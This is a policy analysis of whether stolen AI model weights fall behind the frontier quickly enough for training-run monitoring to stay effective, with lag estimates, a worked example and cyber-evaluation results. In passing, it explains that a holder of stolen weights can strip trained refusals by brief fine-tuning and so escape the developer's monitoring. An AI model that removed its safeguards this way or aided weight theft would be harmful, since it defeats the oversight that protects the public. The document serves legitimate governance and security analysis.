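# Do Stolen AI Models Age Fast Enough for Training-Run Monitoring to Keep Its Force?

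## Stolen weights, training-run monitoring and the argument that links them

A finished AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very large file of numbers called *weights*. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Developers produce the weights in a *training run*, a computation that occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the model to get answers or actions is called *inference*, and a single answer takes almost no computing compared with the training run.

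Several proposals for governing advanced AI build on that difference. If training takes so much hardware, governments or inspectors can notice the large runs and learn who is about to have a powerful model. Theft gets around this monitoring, because a state that copies a finished model from somebody else's servers has no training run to notice. One reply is that a stolen model becomes outdated within months, so the thief has to train a new one to keep up, and the monitors would see that run.

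### What it takes to make a model and to run one

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training the software has the model predict the next token of a text, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly so that the error shrinks. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. For a conventional model, engineers estimate the cost at about six floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary sums that a chip performs) for every weight and every token of training text. Inference costs about two for every weight and every token. Take, purely as an illustration, a model with one trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

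- Training: 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP
- One answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 × 10^12 × 1,000 = 2 × 10^15 FLOP

The training run uses as much compute as 45 billion answers. If each chip sustains 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, an answer takes four seconds on one chip, while the run takes about 21,000 chips for 100 days. Real models vary, and many use only part of their weights for each token, which lowers both figures, but the gap remains very large.

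Estimates for actual models are consistent with this. A study of securing model weights by the American policy research institute RAND (2024) reported that training GPT-4 took thousands of years of chip time and about $78 million, and that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. It put inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. These figures are for models that are now several generations old.

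Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. Engineers know the architecture from memory, and an outsider may be able to infer it from the weights. The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. A company that sells access to its model can monitor customers' requests and cut customers off, but it can't monitor a copy running on someone else's machines. Whoever holds the weights can also remove the model's trained refusals by briefly training it on examples of the opposite behaviour. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) ranked this loss of control as much more damaging than giving away expensive intellectual property.

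RAND's inference price, however, is a price per answer, which suits a small group that wants help with one weapon. A government that wants the model to do the work of thousands of programmers has to pay for an immense number of answers and needs a large stock of chips to produce them. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Stealing a model removes the need for training chips but not for inference chips, so a Chinese thief could have the same model as its American owner and still run far fewer copies of it.

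### Why training became the thing to watch

Only a small number of organisations can carry out a run on the scale of the example above, because it requires buying, housing and powering the chips and keeping them working together for months. A training run also happens before the model exists, so a government that learns of it early has time to ask questions, demand tests or object. Inference gives governments no comparable chance to intervene, because it happens in many places at once and a harmful request looks much like a harmless one from outside the data centre.

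Lawmakers already set regulatory thresholds by training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, and it requires the developer to notify the European Commission. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and requires developers above it to publish safety information and report serious incidents. The illustrative model from the last section would fall between the two thresholds.

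Both laws count the operations used to make a model, and a thief who copies the weights performs none of them. The laws also bind companies that do business in Europe or California, and a foreign intelligence service would not notify regulators under them. Monitoring a state that wants to hide its training runs takes treaty inspectors or spies, and this report considers later whether either would succeed. Even an inspector who watched every large data centre for signs of training would not detect a thief copying a model.

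The stolen weights that the inspector would miss are physically small. RAND estimates that the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, take up terabytes of storage. A security team can spot a transfer of that size out of a company's network more easily than the theft of a document. Once stolen, however, the weights from a training run that occupied a data centre for months can fit on a few hard drives.

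### The ageing argument in four premises

In August 2024 Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, interviewed Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre that produced the study of model weights. She asked him whether stolen weights have limited value, given that the next generation of models will soon surpass them (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*).

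Her question concerns only how much a stolen model is worth. To become a defence of training-run monitoring it needs further steps, and the full chain runs like this:

1. A stolen model ages within months, as other models match or pass it.
2. An aged model no longer matters much.
3. To stay current, the thief must train a successor.
4. Monitoring would notice that training.

If all four hold, stolen weights give the thief a temporary capability, and training-run monitoring keeps its force. After a few months the thief must, like everyone else, either fall behind or start a training run that others can see.

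A stolen model ages only relative to competing models. It answers the same questions equally well a year later, so how fast it ages depends on how fast its competitors improve.

Nevo told Rodriguez that how much ageing matters depends on what the attacker wants the weights for, or on what the defender fears. If the fear is strategic competition over which countries will have the most capable models for purposes such as economic growth, he accepted that ageing is relevant. Even then, he said, a theft might give the attacker "years of advantage" compared with where it would otherwise have been. If the fear is abuse, he saw little comfort in ageing, because a model that evaluators have found can help someone do something terrible can still do so a few months later, when the company has a better one. Nevo said this case concerned him most, and elsewhere in the interview he singled out biological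 weapons as the example on his mind.

His answer disputes the second premise, that an aged model no longer matters much, but only in cases of abuse. The objection is serious because a group that wants to commit one terrible act, and has a model good enough to help, never needs a successor, so it doesn't matter whether monitors would notice the training of one.

Nevo's remark about years of advantage concerns competition, and it came without a calculation. The size of the gain depends on the thief. A gain of years is plausible for a state or criminal group with no capable model of its own. For China it looks too long by now. 80,000 Hours reports that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, so stealing a leading model would move a Chinese developer forward by roughly that much. This small lag has opposite effects on the argument, because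 China gains less from each theft but has the people and much of the infrastructure to build on what it steals.

The other counterarguments fall on different premises.

The first premise, that a stolen model ages within months, holds only if someone keeps building better ones. If the leading developers stopped, by agreement or because a rival had sabotaged their data centres, the stolen model would stay near the frontier for as long as the stop lasted. This is awkward for anyone who wants an enforceable pause in AI development, since a successful pause would also keep stolen weights valuable.

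The third premise, that the thief must train a successor, draws the most objections. A thief who got in once might steal the next model too, and so stay current through someone else's training runs. It might also improve the stolen model by *post-training* (further training after the main run), which can take far fewer chips than training a new model from scratch. A subtler objection accepts that the thief will train a successor but holds that the stolen model could help build it. If the stolen model writes code and runs experiments for the thief's AI researchers, their next model may arrive sooner or need less computing. The stolen weights could then go out of date while the thief's own model kept the advantage gained from them. This objection weakens the conclusion that theft gives only a *passing* capability, even if the premise about training holds.

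The doubts about the fourth premise, that monitoring would notice the training, are practical. A thief might hide the site, divide the run or use methods that need less computing. The objections to the third premise strengthen these doubts, because the smaller the run a thief needs, the harder it is to detect.

The argument is reassuring only if two further assumptions, missing from the list, also hold. The first is that nothing irreversible can happen during the months when the thief holds a frontier model and monitors have nothing to detect. The second is that someone will act when monitors do detect a run, whether through sanctions or through a standing threat of sabotage, as proposed in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence between states.

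### The public record of stolen weights

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley and the ranking member of the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to model weights, and for an account of the companies' defences, according to *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a story by Alper of Reuters, which saw the letters. The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to her requests for comment.

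Khanna gave two reasons, which match the two halves of Nevo's answer. He wrote that a hostile non-state group that stole an advanced model could endanger all of humanity, and that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click. The ageing argument does little to address the first danger. Its reply to the second is that American developers would keep building and regain their lead, so China would have to steal again.

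Before Khanna asked, a group of senators had sent letters to AI companies in April 2026. They asked whether each company believes it can robustly secure its weights against Chinese attackers, how many people have privileged access to the weights, and how that number has changed (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was asked about insider threats and staff vetting. It also reported on classified briefings between Congress and leading AI firms.

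Alper notes that there are few known cases of hostile actors stealing weights. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its day, and the copies could not be recovered. The reports it cites concern Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023 after Meta had given it to selected researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both models leaked through people outside the company who had legitimate access. The ageing argument concerns a different event, in which a state breaks into a leading laboratory and steals its best model.

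Public complaints about Chinese copying mostly describe *distillation*, in which a developer sends another developer's model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers, without ever holding the other model's weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Two months later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A distiller still has to train a model, and monitors might notice that run if it is large enough, whereas a thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without training one.

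Since Khanna's letters, the news has been about spying on the laboratories, and no theft of weights has been confirmed. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia, whom it accuses of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, his lawyer replied that the allegations were out of character and that prosecutors had charged him under a recording statute, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. OpenAI said it had no current indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic summary of reporting by Vox. The article also reports that a security start-up got into Anthropic's internal messages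 in under 12 hours. A former OpenAI researcher said in it that such conversations can reveal how a company trains its models, even to someone who never obtains the weights.

That last point matters for the third and fourth premises. Thiergart points out that unpublished training methods, or *algorithmic secrets*, can be as short as a couple of lines of code, which makes them much harder to guard than terabytes of weights. A thief who has them could train a successor with less trial and error. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, which relied on five people familiar with the matter, reported that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. The five people said some employees had warned top leaders and the board that foreign governments could access sensitive information with relative ease. OpenAI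 answered that it invests heavily in security, and one of the sources said it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

The thin public record is weak evidence that nobody has stolen a frontier model, because a thief has good reason to keep quiet and the owner may not know. Nevo's main example of a sophisticated intrusion was the SolarWinds hack, in which a group that investigators tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in a widely used network-management program. He says the intruders had about 14 months of undetected access to the organisations they chose. An AI company that took that long to discover a theft would learn of it only after its own newer models had surpassed the stolen one.

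## How fast a stolen model falls behind

A stolen model can fall behind in three ways, and the thief loses something different each time:

- Newer frontier models pass it, and the thief no longer has a model as good as the best in the world.
- The thief's own developers, working without it, build a model that matches it. From then on the thief is no better off than if it had never broken in.
- Someone publishes an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone may download, that matches it. The thief then holds nothing that a rival or a criminal group can't have for free.

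A stolen model can fall behind the frontier, the thief's own programme, or free models. Each takes a different length of time from the day of the theft, and not every thief cares about all three. A state that wants to lead in AI cares about the frontier and its own programme. A criminal group has no AI developers, so its advantage lasts until a free model catches up.

### How long a model stays at the top

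Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes a running measure of frontier AI capabilities called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many tests into one score per model, using models that took several tests to estimate how hard each test is. Globaia, which charts the data, explains that the scale is arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is set at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful.

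The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the record at April 2024 instead and found gains of about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it. At 14 or 15 points a year, the top score rises by a little over one point a month. GPT-5.5 scored about eight points higher than GPT-5.

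Thirteen successive models set a new record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026. Going by release dates, each held the top score for an average of 53 days, with a range of 16 to 104. OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records and beat its own previous best about every 65 days. New records used to come much more slowly. GPT-4 led for nearly a year, from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed it in February 2024, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called a record-long lead.

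Losing the top spot can mean very little, though. GPT-5 Pro took it from GPT-5 by 0.3 points, while the margins of error are several points wide. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval, for example, runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Scores also change whenever Epoch AI refits the index. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in the data behind Epoch's May 2026 analysis of open models and 152.6 in the 1 September data.

A stricter test measures the time until the lower bound of some newer model's interval rises above the older model's score. This took 103 days for GPT-5, until Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, and 84 days for GPT-5.2 Pro. A thief who copies a frontier model on release day therefore has a few weeks before one of the best available models is nominally better, and roughly three months before they are clearly better.

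METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, put the doubling time at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using METR's stricter measure, which requires an 80% success rate. If the horizon doubles every four months, a six-month-old model handles tasks about a third as long as the current best model does, or about a quarter as long if the horizon doubles every 89 days.

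But METR's figures are a poor guide to the newest models. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which cut recent models' values by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A lower bound can't show how far one recent model is ahead of another, so METR's data can't be used to measure how fast a model stolen in 2026 falls behind. Epoch's index still can, within its margin of error. Its trend line reaches about 170 at the end of December 2026, and the 90% range for a record model released then is 166 to 176.

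### How far the thief's own models trail

How long a theft helps a country depends on how far behind it was. The lag, L, is the number of months by which the thief's own models trailed the frontier before the theft. For China, the country Khanna and the senators had in mind, 80,000 Hours gives a lag of six and a half months, near the middle of the published estimates.

The longest recent estimate of the lag behind the frontier is about eight months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it that far behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, from mathematics to cyber operations. Developers could not have trained on two of them, according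 to a copy of the evaluation in Hacker News' *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier*. This strengthens the estimate, because a developer can tune a model to public tests and make it look closer to the frontier than it is.

The Chinese company Moonshot then released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and some observers concluded that the lag had disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model placed above Claude Opus 4.8 in the evaluator Arena's text ranking. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. In the comparison that article cites, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above Kimi K3.

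A model's rank doesn't show how far it trails the leaders. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch's index, 3.7 points below GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.2 below Claude Fable 5, or about three to four and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. An American model first beat that score on 5 March, a little over four months before Kimi K3 came out. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi put the gap at four months or more and guessed six. He added that the model probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use.

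Cyber tests give even less support to the idea that China has caught up. Kimi K3 performs "significantly below" the newest frontier models on them, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder describes a CAISI chart in which Chinese and American cyber scores have both risen since early 2025, with the Chinese scores lower throughout. A lag of four to eight months fits all this evidence except Fedasiuk's reading, and six months is a reasonable working value.

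That lag is shorter than China's hardware would suggest. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers estimate Chinese models should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models. So L depends partly on whether Chinese developers can keep querying American models, and it would grow if they couldn't.

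### When anyone can download an equal

For thieves without a laboratory, the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's own service, determines how long a stolen model keeps its advantage. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated this lag at four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. An Epoch AI analysis in October 2025 had estimated the lag at three months.

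The test is generous to open models because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the lag grew from four months to six. The open models trailed by eight points on average, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Six or seven months is the better estimate of how long a stolen model stays ahead of free ones, because the four-month figure counts open models that may not have caught up yet.

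Epoch gives two reasons why even this estimate of the lag may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. Leading developers also don't always release their best models, so the real frontier may be ahead of the one in the data.

A lag measured on general ability can also mislead about a particular skill. The most careful study of the lag in cyberattack skills is UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might manage to those that require more than ten years' experience. It also ran models ten times each through "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It estimates that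 the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated network it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They also lack active defenders, so the results are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how either would fare against a real company. Consistent with this lag, CAISI's own tests led it to judge GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed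 American models.

More recent figures lie at the upper end of that range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported on 16 October 2026 that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 had reached the cyber capabilities of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. A September test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture showed a lag of about seven months.

These numbers all measure how long earlier frontier models kept their lead over free ones, but a thief wants to know how long the newest model will keep its lead. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, a model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, already had 60, and the calculation can't show when an open model will reach that score.

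UK AISI also cautions that the four-to-seven-month lag in its cyber result doesn't predict whether open models will follow the April 2026 jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were some of the largest it has seen since it began testing. Epoch AI tried to measure the jump by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a cyber version of its index. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can build a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). According to jc-aiwiki's summary, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months.

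If open models stay six months behind the old trend, a model seven months ahead of that trend would keep its lead over them for about 13 months. Open models may well make a similar jump and catch up sooner. But an average lag is a bad forecast for a model this far ahead of the trend, which is the sort a spy would most want.

### A worked example

Suppose a thief copies a model with an index score of 167 on the day of its release. That is about where Epoch's trend line stands in mid-October 2026. The frontier rises by 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month, and the thief's own developers are six months behind it (L = 6). After *t* months:

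- the frontier stands at 167 + 1.25*t*
- the stolen model still stands at 167
- the best model that the thief could have built by itself stands at 167 + 1.25(*t* − 6)

The thief uses whichever of its two models is better.

| Months since the theft | Frontier | Thief's own model | Thief's best model | Gap to the frontier | Gain from the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 167 | 159.5 | 167 | 0 | 7.5 |
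| 2 | 169.5 | 162 | 167 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 172 | 164.5 | 167 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 174.5 | 167 | 167 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 177 | 169.5 | 169.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

On the day of the theft, the thief matches the best developer in the world, 7.5 points above where it would otherwise be. It then falls one month further behind each month. After six months, its developers reach 167, the stolen model's score, on their own. From then on, the gap to the frontier stays at 7.5 points, or six months, as it would have without the theft. In general, the thief is *t* months behind after *t* months, until the gap reaches L, its lag without the theft.

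The gain is therefore largest at the start and averages three months over the six-month window. Both the window and the average gain grow in proportion to the thief's lag, L, so the total benefit grows with the square of L. A thief 13 months behind, where China's computing power alone would put it, gets nearly five times the benefit of a thief six months behind.

Real releases come in steps, so the thief would keep its position for some weeks and then drop back a few points at once. The example also leaves out three things that would help the thief: using the stolen model to speed up its own research, stealing again, and a halt in frontier progress. With those set aside, the first premise of the ageing argument holds up well for a thief like China, whose advantage shrinks from the first month and is gone in about half a year.

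### What makes the window longer or shorter

Faster progress can widen the gap in what the models can do without changing the length of the window. If the frontier rose by 30 points a year and the thief's programme still trailed by six months, the window would still last six months, but the theft would be worth 15 points on the first day instead of 7.5. Zvi made much the same point about Kimi K3, which he thinks is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models were, "but the months are denser now".

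The date of the theft matters more. L counts from the moment a model joins the public frontier, so if the thief copies a model three months after its release, the window is L − 3 months. If it copies the model three months before release, the window is L + 3 months, because the thief's own developers will still take until L months after release to match it.

AI companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 and did not release it to the public. It did not release the later Mythos 5 either, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that outsiders therefore could not evaluate it independently. The public could use Claude Fable 5, but its safeguards interfere with its scores. When they flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 may answer instead, which happened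 on roughly 8% of tasks in one set of tests by Artificial Analysis. A thief with the weights could remove such safeguards, so a public score can understate what the stolen model can do.

When developers hold back their best models, a stolen copy also ages more slowly because rivals can't distill a model they can't query and would have to match it with less help. This is one reason to be cautious about applying the four-to-eight-month range to unreleased models, since all the estimates behind it come from models that people outside the developer could test.

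The supply of open-weight models could also shrink. Anthropic writes in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving away from open releases and keeping their best models private. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, and the pattern isn't uniform. Moonshot planned from the start to publish the weights of Kimi K3, while Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as an online service. If open releases stopped, a criminal group's stolen model would keep its value for longer. The change would matter little to a Chinese state thief, which could presumably use its country's unpublished models anyway.

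In the same paper, Anthropic estimates that the US is "at least several months" ahead, and says that tighter export controls and an end to large-scale distillation might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. L would then be 12 to 24. Stolen weights would put China a year or two ahead of its own programme on the first day, and the window would stay open just as long. If the US gets better at holding China back by other means, a stolen model becomes more valuable and its ageing less reassuring.

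### When stolen weights aren't worth much

Banerjee's short post *Why Steal Model Weights?* covers the opposite case, in which L is very small. He labels it hastily written, and it lists motives more than it develops an argument, but its reasoning on value is clear. A thief who wants money could offer the stolen model as an online service, but would lose to the original developer, who has more chips and lower costs. The thief could also try to sell the weights to another government, perhaps for more than $100 million. But if open-weight models are only "a couple months" behind the frontier, the buyer can get something nearly as good for free. The weights also wouldn't help the thief much in building the next model, since they reveal the architecture and little else.

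Uren (2026) similarly argued in the Lawfare newsletter *Seriously Risky Business* that progress in open-weight models had made the debate about restricting Mythos moot, because malicious users would get the offensive skills anyway.

Both arguments depend on how short the open-weight lag is. The lag is nearer six months than two by the stricter methods, and the newest closed models were still well ahead on cyber tasks a month after Uren wrote. Six months matters a great deal to a government that wants to break into networks now, but much less to a buyer who wants a chatbot or a coding assistant. Banerjee is probably right about thieves who mean to sell the weights. But his list also includes misuse such as weapons development, where Nevo found little reassurance in the ageing of stolen models.

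He makes one exception, for unreleased models that speed up AI research. He thinks there is "decent value" in stealing those. His example is an imaginary GPT-8 that OpenAI uses internally to do research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor and might overtake the leader. He suspects that even an unreleased model may not be worth stealing if it doesn't speed up research.

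The fivefold figure is his illustration, not a measurement, but the exception is sound. An unreleased model has the longest window because the thief gets it before anyone else can use it, query it or copy its answers. The public data are also least informative about this case, since every lag figure above comes from models that outsiders could test.

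## What an outdated model can still be used for

By the last section's figures, a thief like China is no further ahead in AI after half a year than if it had stolen nothing. But the stolen model can still do everything it could on the day of the theft. So, contrary to the second premise, an old model may still matter, depending on what the thief wants to do with it.

For some uses, a model has to be better than the opponent's. A trading firm's model makes money by acting on prices before other firms' models do, so last year's best model may earn nothing now. For other uses, a model only has to be good enough for the task. A model that could break into a badly protected hospital network in January can still do so in December, however good newer models are, unless the hospital has improved its security.

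In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner makes a similar distinction for governments between "frontier targets" and "fixed-capability targets". Knowing how fast AI is advancing is a frontier target, so a government can concentrate on the few developers with the largest training runs. To stop novices from hacking the power grid, a fixed-capability target, it has to control every model above a certain level, while the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. Toner counts AI-aided bioweapons as a fixed-capability problem too, and Nevo's worry about abuse is of the same kind.

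### Why dangerous capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain with one simple model why old capabilities get cheap while the frontier keeps moving. They write the performance that a developer can reach as

performance = f_t(investment)

where investment is what the developer spends on training compute, and f_t describes how well money turns into performance at time *t*. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so f_t rises over time. This has two consequences:

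- The *access effect*: a fixed level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it.
- The *performance effect*: a fixed budget buys more performance over time, so the biggest spenders stay ahead.

Suppose a dangerous capability appears once a model passes some level of performance. A large AI company reaches that level first. Later a medium-sized company can afford a model that good, and eventually an individual can. By then the large company's models are far above that level.

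The access effect can be quick. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. Pilz and colleagues also report that better methods halved the computation for such tasks every nine months, and that chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years. Together these rates halve the cost every six and a half months. At that pace, a group with a hundredth of the leader's budget would wait 6.5 × log₂(100), or about 43 months, before it could train a model as good as the leader's first one. These rates come from image recognition, so 43 months is only an illustration. Toner has a similar impression, writing that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

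A thief doesn't have to wait for the access effect. Pilz and colleagues assume in their basic model that people can use only the models they train themselves, but they list published weights and industrial espionage among the exceptions. By the last section's figures, published weights cut the wait to six or seven months.

The performance effect offers some reassurance about misuse, because the leading developers still have better models than the thief and can use them for defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of security tools that find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They also say that the leader's advantage disappears when a task has a ceiling beyond which a better model adds almost nothing, and that even without a ceiling, a better model may not help the defender much in a field that strongly favours the attacker.

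### The time society has to prepare

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it spreads to everyone. During this period, people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare, for example by helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security or by stockpiling protective equipment for an epidemic. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a related case for adaptation alongside limits on what AI models can do.

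*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. Toner argues against this approach, which she thinks would have to become more and more intrusive as those capabilities required less computing. She compares it to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. She does support delaying a capability's spread for a while, because that lengthens the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it, since preparation can start earlier.

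Theft shortens the time defenders have to prepare, at least against the thief. If an equal open-weight model would appear six months after a closed model's release, a thief who copies the closed model after three months cuts that time in half. A thief who copies it before release may leave defenders no time, since nobody outside the company yet knows what the model can do. Defenders would notice an open-weight release, but a state would keep its theft secret, so they might not realise that their time had run out.

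Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, provides a way to work out how much this matters. In this model, giving selected defenders early access to a new AI system creates a head start only if they finish deploying their protection before two other events: an adversary obtaining an adequate substitute and the public release of the model. Each side has a constant chance per month of getting there, which is a simplification. If defenders deploy at rate μ, adversaries obtain a substitute at rate λ and the public release comes at time τ, the probability that the defenders win is

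P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95 a year, so an adversary takes about a year on average to get a substitute, whether by theft, distillation, its own development or some other route. Here τ is six months, roughly when an equally capable open-weight model might appear. Adding one expected successful theft a year, to represent a more determined thief, raises λ to 1.95. The added theft rate and the two deployment times below are illustrative.

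| Average time to deploy protection | Defenders finish first, baseline | Defenders finish first, more theft |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 93% | 86% |
| One year | 32% | 26% |

The extra theft lowers the defenders' chance of winning the race by six or seven percentage points in either row, while taking a year instead of a month to deploy lowers it by about 60. On these assumptions, the defenders' speed matters far more than whether somebody steals the model, and slow defenders usually lose even without the theft.

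### Cyberattacks

Newer models should help defenders most in cybersecurity, because a model that can find flaws in software for an attacker can find the same flaws for its maintainers. If a company searched its code with the latest model and fixed every flaw it found, a thief with an older model would have little left to exploit.

The best evidence on what the attacking models can do comes from the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (UK AISI, April 2026) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack described in the last section. It succeeded in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens, and the institute expected a larger budget to improve the results further.

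A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten runs. It was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten runs, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With only ten runs each, the rise from three successes to six could be chance. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, because the earlier version never completed that network. Two copies stolen a few weeks apart could therefore differ in ability even if they had the same product name.

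Other developers weren't far behind. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs in the institute's first report and three of ten in its later one. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) said that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. But the test networks were undefended and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

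On 1 December the institute published a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

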